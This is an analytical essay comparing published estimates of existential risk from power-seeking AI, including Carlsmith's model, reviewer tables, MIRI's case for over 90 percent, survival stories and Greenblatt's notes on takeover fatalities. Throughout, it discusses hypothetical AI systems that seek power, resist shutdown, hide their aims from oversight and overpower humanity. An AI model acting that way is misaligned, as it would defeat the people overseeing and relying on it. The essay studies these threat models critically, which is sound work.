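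The fourth and fifth steps include a forecast about policy. Carlsmith imagined that failures would lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans, and he pointed out that people have limited nuclear power and avoided human cloning. So his 5 percent is not an estimate for a world without a policy response. If both steps were certain in such a world, multiplying his other four numbers would still give only about 20 percent, or about 30 percent if the systems were also certain to be feasible. He counted regulation among the things that make unsafe systems less attractive to deploy, so the third step would also be more likely without it. But for the total to exceed 90 percent, that step would have to be close to certain.

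Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He also had reasons to think the estimate might be too high. He suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The estimate is also for disempowerment rather than extinction.

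In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He gave no reasons there, and he does not seem to have published new values for the steps. He must have become more pessimistic about a step after the first, or about catastrophes that the six steps leave out, because even certainty in the first step, that the systems would be feasible by 2070, raises the product only to 7.9 percent.

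### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of a draft, and Carlsmith published them in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added two more, for a total of twelve. The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and a computer scientist, and most of them gave their own estimates for the same six steps. All figures below are percentages.

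| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Serious damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99 | 50 | None given | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
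| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
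| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | Merged | 95 | Merged | Merged | 95 | Over 77 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from two estimates by the philosopher Thorstad, who put the third step at 0.1 percent and the fifth at 0.5 percent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for both, his total would be 0.7 percent, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's. Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

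The nine other reviewers who kept the steps separate and gave usable numbers for them differ little on the incentives and the final step, where the highest answer is at most about twice the lowest. They disagree much more about when the systems will be feasible, how hard alignment is, whether serious damage will follow and whether that damage will grow into disempowerment. On each of those, the highest answer is roughly five to nine times the lowest.

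Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2 percent, but for opposite reasons. Wallace, a philosopher, thought the systems would probably not be feasible by 2070, but that serious damage would be very likely if they were and the second and third steps also came true. The engineer thought the systems would almost certainly be feasible, but that people would probably prevent serious damage. If all three learned that such systems could be built, and kept their other numbers, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 percent, the engineer's to only 2.5 percent, and Soares's to 90 percent, because most of Soares's remaining hope lay in the systems taking longer than he expected.

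Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gathered reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith added these reviews to the collection in October 2023. The superforecasters' median answers were higher than his on the first three steps (80, 90 and 58 percent) and much lower on the rest (25, 5 and 40 percent). They put the chance that all six steps come true at 1 percent. Carlsmith said the reviews had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own model but had not changed his views much.

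The reviewers' later statements suggest that the main disagreement has lasted. Kokotajlo more recently put the probability of catastrophe at 70 percent, close to his 65 percent here, though the two estimates may not have the same deadline. Soares has since put it at 95 percent or more, assuming current trends continue. Because of that condition, the difference from his 77 percent here may not mean that he changed his mind. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity.

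### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third step doesn't show how unsure he was about it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to a 2022 essay contest by a writer with a background in health economics, examines that uncertainty. It keeps the structure of Carlsmith's model but replaces each single number with a distribution, a range of possible values with a weight on each. The technique came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study whether other civilisations exist.

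To get the distributions, the author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey asked them to assume that someone invents AGI, which removes Carlsmith's first step, and dropped his deadline of 2070. The author also added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI system a catastrophic task.

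| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8 percent | 75.6 percent |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5 percent | 69.3 percent |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1 percent | 85.9 percent |
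| This grows into permanent disempowerment | 57.0 percent | 75.9 percent |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 percent | 91.1 percent |
| Product of the averages | 18.7 percent | 29.6 percent |
| Average answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2 percent | 39.1 percent |

The model then draws a value for each step from its distribution and multiplies the values to give the risk in one possible world. It repeats this many times to produce a large set of worlds. The author's best estimate from this exercise was 1.6 percent, less than a tenth of the 18.7 percent that the averages give. More than half of the probability was on worlds with a risk below 3 percent.

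A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and for each step the true probability is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90 percent | Number of worlds, out of eight | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9 percent |
| Two | 3 | 8.1 percent |
| One | 3 | 0.9 percent |
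| None | 1 | 0.1 percent |

The average risk is 12.5 percent, but seven of the eight worlds are safer than that, because a single low value makes the whole product small. The typical world therefore looks safer than the average, and the few dangerous worlds are very dangerous. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in, for instance by estimating the chance that alignment turns out to be easy.

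That is useful advice for planning research, but 1.6 percent is a poor estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who can't tell which of the eight worlds they are in should put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5 percent, the average risk across all eight, including the one dangerous world. By the same reasoning, if the model draws each step independently from the survey answers, the probability of catastrophe is the average over all its worlds, about 18.7 percent.

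The result also depends on the draws being independent. If alignment is harder than people expect, it may be harder at every step, so the high values would occur together. When all three steps in the small example are either high or low together, half the worlds have a risk of 72.9 percent and half have 0.1 percent, and the average rises from 12.5 to 36.5 percent. The author acknowledged that the result holds only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the risk. The survey also had weaknesses, including ambiguous questions, and its self-described experts may have become experts because they were already worried.

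### The multiple-stage fallacy

According to that essay, people who reason about a chain of steps tend to overestimate the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think they tend to underestimate it. Soares wrote in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that even his own 77 percent seemed a bit too low, probably because he had not fully allowed for what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's objection is that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability.

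Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so at most about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. A low figure in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely misjudged the later stages, because a candidate who had won the early contests would be much stronger than the one he was picturing in 2015.

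This is the flight-delay error again, but harder to avoid. Even a forecaster who knows that the probabilities must be conditional struggles to imagine being surprised four times and to revise their beliefs as much as the real events would make them. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. For example, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so each extra step lowers the product a little further.

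The size of this last effect depends on the number of steps. Suppose a judge moves every probability a quarter of the way towards 50 percent, so that a true 90 percent becomes 80 percent. The first event below has six steps, each with a true probability of 90 percent, and the second has six steps at 60 percent each. In the three-step version, the judge considers the steps in pairs, and each pair has a true probability of 81 percent for the first event and 36 percent for the second.

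| How the judge estimates the event | Likely event | Unlikely event |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 53 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Directly, as one step | 52 percent | 16 percent |
| As three steps | 39 percent | 6.2 percent |
| As six steps | 26 percent | 3.6 percent |

Yudkowsky's criticism is correct for the likely event, where going from three steps to six lowers the estimate from 39 to 26 percent, further from the truth. For the unlikely event, the same judge's direct estimate is the least accurate, and splitting the event into steps removes most of the error. So we need some idea of how probable the steps really are to tell whether splitting helps or harms an estimate of AI risk, and the two sides disagree about those probabilities.

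The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome a forecaster splits. Soares objected that Carlsmith split the wrong one, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Lifland raised a similar concern. If survival were the likely event in the table, the judge who split it into six steps would put survival at 26 percent and catastrophe at 74 percent, when the true chance of catastrophe was 47 percent.

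Carlsmith had anticipated this charge and replied that a direct estimate, or one with very few steps, can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require a long list. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better. As a check, he reduced his argument to three steps. He gave a 65 percent probability that the systems would be feasible, 35 percent that alignment would be much harder, and 20 percent that the resulting systems would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against the bias, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

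Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is one day revived, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, answered that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he could find no other route to success likely enough to include. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add steps. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row, but he defended the method in general. Businesses routinely multiply the fractions of people who continue at each stage on the way to a purchase, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final fraction. The comparison supports him less with AI, because a business can count its customers at every stage and there are no similar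 data for superintelligence.

There is some evidence of how large the bias is in practice. The people surveyed for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave 23.2 percent when asked directly, while the product of their average answers was 18.7 percent. For the experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his stated total was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave for all six steps together. The product is lower in every case, as Yudkowsky predicts, but the gaps could have other causes. A direct answer can include routes that the steps leave out, and multiplying a group's averages or medians does not normally give the average or median of its members' products.

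Even a fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's original 5 percent only to about 25 percent. Soares reached 77 percent with the same three steps as Carlsmith's shorter version, so the number of steps cannot explain much of the difference between them. Soares gave the three steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, while Carlsmith gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent. They differ most on how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power, and on whether people could stop the systems that do.

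## What argument takes the figure above 90 percent?

Soares gives his reasons for expecting catastrophe at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *The Problem*, an essay MIRI published on its website in February 2025, makes a similar case and, unlike MIRI's briefing, gives a probability. Without "an aggressive near-term policy response", MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent. The response they have in mind is a worldwide halt, and they don't say by when extinction would happen.

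The case has five premises:

1. People will build superintelligence unless somebody stops them.
2. Present methods produce systems whose goals nobody chooses precisely.
3. Goals that arise in this way are very unlikely to favour human survival.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would not get a second try.

To put the probability of extinction above 90 percent by this argument, a person has to be more than 90 percent sure that all five are true together.

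### Building a superintelligence

The leading AI companies say they want AI that can do anything a person can do, and MIRI's staff see no reason for progress to stop there. Their main example is the board game Go. In about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started without any record of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Computers also have physical advantages over brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A company can get ten times the computing power by buying more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Recursive self-improvement may speed up progress further.

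In the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) discuss several reasons to doubt this premise. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities rather than a single quantity that can keep rising. Language models may never learn to plan well, however large they become, and developers may run out of human writing to train them on. The philosophers reply that a mind with ordinary human thoughts would still be superintelligent if it ran a trillion times faster, and that millions of human-level systems could be dangerous enough if they controlled the economy and the weapons. They also think the limits of language models matter more over decades than over millennia. That last reply supports a figure with no deadline, like MIRI's, but gives little support to one that covers only ten years.

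### Goals that nobody chose

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and many different goals could lead to the same outputs. In the online material that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might acquire a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn during training, but a much more intelligent version could pursue them in ways that have nothing to do with barns. Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution as a precedent, since it selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and left us with a taste for sugar and fat that now makes people ill. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the same premise, that nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system any specific goal, before criticising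 the overall case.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog objected in a review of the book that evolution is a poor guide to what developers can do. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead. They can decide what character they want, train for it in many different settings, and punish any attempt to seize power more heavily than other faults. An alignment researcher at MIRI replied that developers can only prepare for situations somebody foresees. Condoms did not exist while our ancestors were evolving, and no training data can cover the technologies that a superintelligence would invent. The reply shows that training could fail in this way, but not that it nearly always would. People keep some of their values when they meet new technology, and the two sides mainly disagree about how often an AI system would do the same.

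The next premise is that the resulting goals would be bad for us. MIRI argues that a system good at long, difficult tasks keeps finding ways around obstacles, including people who try to shut it down or change its goals. More resources and control would help it achieve almost any goal, while people use up resources and could build a rival system. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets because nearly all of them would turn out badly for us.

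The objection is that people could survive alongside an AI whose goals were not good, as long as those goals did not conflict with human life. Cappelen and colleagues imagine systems that care only about obscure mathematics, or that leave for space. Bentham's Bulldog points out that most people's ambitions do not require them to conquer the Earth. The lottery comparison is also weaker than it looks, because training does not pick goals at random from all possible goals. The share of possible goals that would be bad for people is therefore not the probability that an AI will have one of them.

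Cappelen and colleagues argue convincingly that the indifferent systems would be no use to anyone. If an AI flew off into space, its developers would keep working until they had one that stayed and did its job. But this does not show that the useful systems would be hostile, and Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence matter most here. A critic in the same journal complained that the paper never establishes that very powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They also stress that they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which even ordinary states pose a serious risk of extinction.

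### Winning, with only one attempt

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, and would defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that AI has many separate advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which could be enough for it to outperform people quickly.

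Being more intelligent than people does not guarantee that an AI could defeat them, though. Bentham's Bulldog observes that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person of the twentieth century, could not have conquered the world from a computer terminal. The societies that did conquer others had armies and could run huge numbers of experiments. There may not even be a cheap technology capable of killing everyone. MIRI accepts that faster thinking would not speed up everything else equally, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not make a trip to the supermarket a hundred times faster. It expects a superintelligence to save time by simulating more and testing less, and by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than people can. The MIRI researcher who answered Bentham's Bulldog added that software can copy itself, earn money and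 operate machines, so it would not be limited to thinking. These replies are convincing for a system that has had time to gather money and equipment, but less so for the first system to surpass human intelligence, which would have to acquire those things without anybody stopping it.

The last premise is that developers may not be able to learn from their mistakes with a superintelligence. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but MIRI argues that tests on a system that cannot take over do not reveal what it would do if it could. Similarly, watching a politician play a board game does not show whether they would abuse power. Once a superintelligence has a real chance to take control, a failure may be final. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this school of thought as holding that once somebody activates an unaligned superintelligence,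 nobody can ever regain control of it or change its goals.

If AI improves gradually, researchers might get many useful tries before the decisive one. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one reader thought that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover three times less likely, which would lower a 90 percent estimate to 30 percent. MIRI answers that many of the important problems do not appear in weaker systems, and that using unaligned AI to align its successors is unsound because nobody could trust the work. But people can often check a solution they could not have found themselves, so this answer depends on alignment being unusually hard to check.

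A gradual path might also bring alarming accidents that persuade governments to intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clumsy enough to get caught is not the one that kills everyone, and that people may not respond to the warning by stopping its successors. The possibility of intervention hardly affects a figure that assumes no policy response, because a government-ordered shutdown would be a policy response. The three-year period would still help, but only through what each company chose to do with it.

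### What has to go right

In July 2022, Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 percent in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which he posted under the username So8res. He was answering people who thought he was predicting a very specific path to disaster. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough, so he argued that survival needs a long list of things to go right.

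His list has three parts. First, circumstances must allow a rescue. Some plan for using early AI to protect humanity must exist, a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers must solve alignment, which means foreseeing every lethal problem and doing much of the work before they have a real system to study. Third, the organisation that develops the technology first must be able to tell true solutions from false ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking it to less careful rivals.

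This reverses the arithmetic of Carlsmith's chain. If each of the three parts had a 46 percent chance of going right, and they were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 10 percent. Moderate odds on each part would therefore put the chance of ruin at about 90 percent. But a civilisation that handles one part well will probably handle the others well too. If the parts always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 46 percent.

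Soares raises this objection himself. He accepts that however long the list gets, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also allows that excellent work on one part could make up for poor work on another. But he thinks he is probably right about competence, and cites the American government's response to Covid-19. His high figure therefore depends more on one judgment, that people will handle AI badly, than on the length of the list.

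The list also describes only one way to survive, in which a careful organisation builds aligned AI and uses it to protect everyone. Soares mentions another, copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI, but is pessimistic about it. Even if he has shown that the main way is unlikely to work, a figure above 90 percent is justified only if all the other ways are unlikely too.

### Four ways to survive

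Cappelen and colleagues try to list those ways. They call each one a survival story:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Ban.** Humanity forbids research that would make AI that powerful. The paper calls this a cultural plateau.
- **Alignment.** Very powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
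- **Oversight.** Very powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. That puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to say what they expect to save humanity. The exercise is useful, but someone with consistent beliefs will get the same probability whether they begin with survival or with destruction.

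The paper argues that a ban is unlikely because few decision-makers see an emergency, everyone wants the benefits of AI, and a country or company that stops alone still faces the risks its rivals create. The most promising way to overcome these obstacles may be an accident large enough to frighten people but small enough for humanity to survive. A safety measure that prevents such an accident could therefore also prevent a ban.

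Oversight faces a different difficulty, which is that human supervisors, shutdown switches and lie detectors for AI all fail sometimes, and small risks accumulate. A 0.1 percent risk each year adds up to 1 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with the next few thousand years, and they define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their reasons for expecting oversight to fail therefore give much weaker support for expecting extinction within a decade.

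They estimate the overall probability by multiplying the chances that each route fails, assuming each time that the earlier routes have failed. They give five illustrative sets of numbers. The last column below leaves out the ban because we are assuming no policy response.

| Outlook | Plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed | The same without a ban |
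|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Moderate optimist | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 6 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 22 percent | 27 percent |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent | 48 percent | 68 percent |
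| Pessimist | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 66 percent | 73 percent |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a 5 to 25 percent chance, which puts the probability of destruction between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24, an arithmetic error.) They conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent and that the strong optimist's position is unreasonable. For example, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of preventing destruction, keeping the risk below 5 percent requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds.

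In the pessimist's row, every route has a 90 percent chance of failing, yet the figure without a ban is only 73 percent. Having no policy response at all may raise the figure more than removing the ban does, because laws and joint commitments could also fund alignment research or require companies to monitor their systems. Without such measures, alignment and oversight would presumably fail more often, but they would have to fail much more often to bring the figure above 90 percent.

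### What a total above 90 percent requires

If n routes each fail with probability x, given that the earlier ones failed, then all of them fail with probability x^n. For that probability to exceed 90 percent, x has to be greater than the nth root of 0.9. For it to reach Soares's 95 percent, x has to be at least the nth root of 0.95.

| What has to happen | Each probability for a total of 90 percent | Each probability for a total of 95 percent |
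|---|---|---|
| Two routes fail (alignment and oversight) | 94.9 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Three routes fail (no ban) | 96.5 percent | 98.3 percent |
| Four routes fail | 97.4 percent | 98.7 percent |
| Five premises are true | 97.9 percent | 99.0 percent |
| A chain of six steps comes true | 98.3 percent | 99.1 percent |

The probabilities of failure do not have to be equal, but each must be above 90 percent. If one route has a 10 percent chance of working, the total cannot exceed 90 percent, even if every other route is certain to fail. For example, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten us cannot consistently give a figure above 90 percent, whatever they believe about alignment.

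The claim in the book's title is easier to support than MIRI's figure. "If anyone builds it" rules out a technical plateau, which leaves two routes to survival, and each must fail about 95 percent of the time for the probability of extinction to exceed 90 percent. MIRI's figure assumes only that governments do not respond, so it also has to account for the possibility that nobody manages to build a superintelligence.

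### When failures share a cause

Multiplying these numbers can make a high total seem less plausible than it is, because the routes, like Carlsmith's steps, may share causes. If they do, the failure of one should make us much more pessimistic about the next. Cappelen and colleagues mention one shared cause, strategic conflict between a system and humanity, which would make the system harder both to align and to control. Human incompetence would be another, if Soares is right about how common it is.

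Suppose someone is 92 percent sure that we live in a hard world, where AI advances quickly, hides its aims well and belongs to careless companies. There, each of the three routes that remain without a ban fails 99 percent of the time. In the other 8 percent of cases the world is easier, and each route fails half the time. Considered alone, each route fails 95.1 percent of the time (0.92 × 99 + 0.08 × 50). Multiplying that number by itself three times gives 86 percent. The correct total is higher:

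0.92 × 0.99³ + 0.08 × 0.5³ = 0.903

Accounting for the common cause raises the total from 86 to just over 90 percent. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same total. The technical plateau fails with a probability of 95.1 percent. Its failure is evidence that we live in the hard world, so the probability that alignment fails rises to 96.9 percent. If alignment fails too, the probability that oversight fails rises to 97.9 percent. These later figures follow from a belief about the world that is less extreme than they are.

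A common cause can help the argument only to a point, because the chance that every route fails cannot exceed the chance that the most promising one fails. For a figure above 90 percent, each route must have less than a 10 percent chance of working even with a perfect common cause, compared with 3.5 percent if the routes are unrelated. A common cause replaces several very confident judgements with one, which still has to be right. The person in the example had to be 92 percent sure of living in the hard world.

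The effect of a common cause also depends on how the argument is built. If any one of several routes could save us, a common cause makes destruction more likely, because the routes fail together. It makes survival more likely when several things must all go right, as on Soares's list, because they succeed together. MIRI's case has both features, since there are several ways to survive and each needs several things to go right. A ban, for instance, requires leaders to accept that AI is extremely dangerous, to value safety above AI's benefits, and to coordinate with their rivals.

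Combining the two can produce a very high figure from moderate numbers. Suppose each of the three remaining routes needs three things to go right, and each thing has a 32 percent chance of going right if the earlier ones did. Each route then has a 3.3 percent chance of working, and the chance that all three fail is 90.5 percent, even though each step has only a 68 percent chance of going wrong. This time, optimists can raise the multiple-stage objection.

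### From 2.6 percent to more than 90

Bentham's Bulldog used nearly the same structure as the philosophers and got a very different answer. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. His estimate covers misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, which is broader than extinction.

| What could prevent it | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
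|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI that pursues goals | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Ordinary training gives it acceptable goals | 70 percent | 27 percent |
| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed | 70 percent | 8.1 percent |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting AI down | 60 percent | 3.2 percent |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20 percent | 2.6 percent |

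He is optimistic about ordinary training because it rewards the behaviour people want, and because the models he has seen are mostly friendly and do not plan takeovers in their written reasoning. If ordinary training fails, he expects researchers to read a system's internal states, test it in situations that look like chances to misbehave, and get help from AI that does not yet have dangerous goals. He compares the shutdown after a near miss to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. He lowered the last number from 30 percent after learning that an advanced model might run on an ordinary computer. He thinks there is perhaps an 8 percent risk that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as misuse. He considers himself an optimist but calls even a 2.6 percent risk insane.

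His 2.6 percent allows for a shutdown after a near miss, which would normally count as a policy response, so it is not an estimate for a world without one. Without that step, his figure rises to 6.5 percent. His first number also includes a small chance of a global ban, but even if somebody were certain to build superintelligence, the result would be only 7.2 percent. The policy condition therefore explains very little of the difference between his estimate and MIRI's.

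The MIRI researcher's reply concentrated on the two alignment steps. If ordinary training has already failed, then alignment has turned out to be hard, and better methods have to work despite that. Yet several of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for hope at the second step are forms of the training that failed, and he discussed reading the system's written reasoning at both steps. If the second attempt at alignment adds nothing, his figure without a policy response rises from 6.5 to 21.6 percent. This correction is the most damaging part of the reply, but it still leaves him far below 90 percent. Even if he became certain that alignment would fail, he would reach only 72 percent, because he gives a 10 percent chance that nobody builds such a system and a 20 percent chance that it could not defeat us.

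The researcher also disputed the 60 percent estimate for a shutdown, which would require people to notice the danger, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less forever. He also objected to choosing a moderate number for each step because the future is uncertain. Someone who gave humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years would seem cautious at every step but end up with a 63 percent chance of extinction. Bentham's Bulldog had noted that five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of going wrong, have only a 59 percent chance of all going wrong. Another reader replied that this figure is too low if his estimates for the steps are wrong for the same reason.

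Other reviewers accept much of the argument but are less confident in its conclusion. In a summary of his review, quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 40 percent and calls it high but not extremely high. He recommends pursuing many technical and political measures at once, most of which would each help a little. A ban is the obvious priority only for someone who thinks these measures will almost certainly fail. Another reviewer complained that the book gives reasons why superintelligence might kill everyone but never explains why its authors are nearly certain that it would.

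The MIRI researcher partly agreed. He wrote that the book is a short introduction for the public, that its authors are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none, and that a non-expert reader should not finish it as pessimistic as they are. Years of failed attempts are evidence that alignment is hard, but outsiders cannot easily judge how strong that evidence is. Many other researchers also know of no solution they trust, but most of them do not conclude that failure is almost certain.

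## If AI took control, would everyone die?

An AI takeover could happen without everyone dying, but MIRI's argument treats the two events as one. Someone who is sure of a takeover but expects survivors is predicting disempowerment rather than extinction.

If we leave aside extinction without a takeover, the relation is:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

The product cannot exceed either of the two numbers on the right.

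| Probability of takeover | Extinction, if it follows 25 percent of takeovers | If it follows 50 percent | If it follows 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 9 percent | 17.5 percent | 33 percent |
| 70 percent | 17.5 percent | 35 percent | 66.5 percent |
| 95 percent | 24 percent | 47.5 percent | 90 percent |

Other routes to extinction, such as a war or pandemic that people start with the help of obedient AI, contribute little to a very high estimate of extinction risk. They matter only in futures without a takeover, which have a 10 percent chance for someone who puts takeover at 90 percent. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, that person's total would be only 32.5 percent, even if every future without a takeover also ended in extinction.

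### One chance in four

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, extinction is about 25 percent likely and about 50 percent of living people would die in expectation. The second figure is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to everyone dying. He warns that the subject is very speculative and that he put little effort into the notes.

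Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. His unusual definition of death includes changing someone without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain so that they approve of the AI. It excludes uploading (scanning a brain and running it on a computer) if the person agrees or would agree after thinking it over. If the only remaining people were willing uploads, he therefore wouldn't count that as extinction, though most people probably would.

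He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | Not stated; on average 25 percent of people die | 5 percent |

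The chances of extinction add up to about 23 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which brings the average share of people killed to roughly half.

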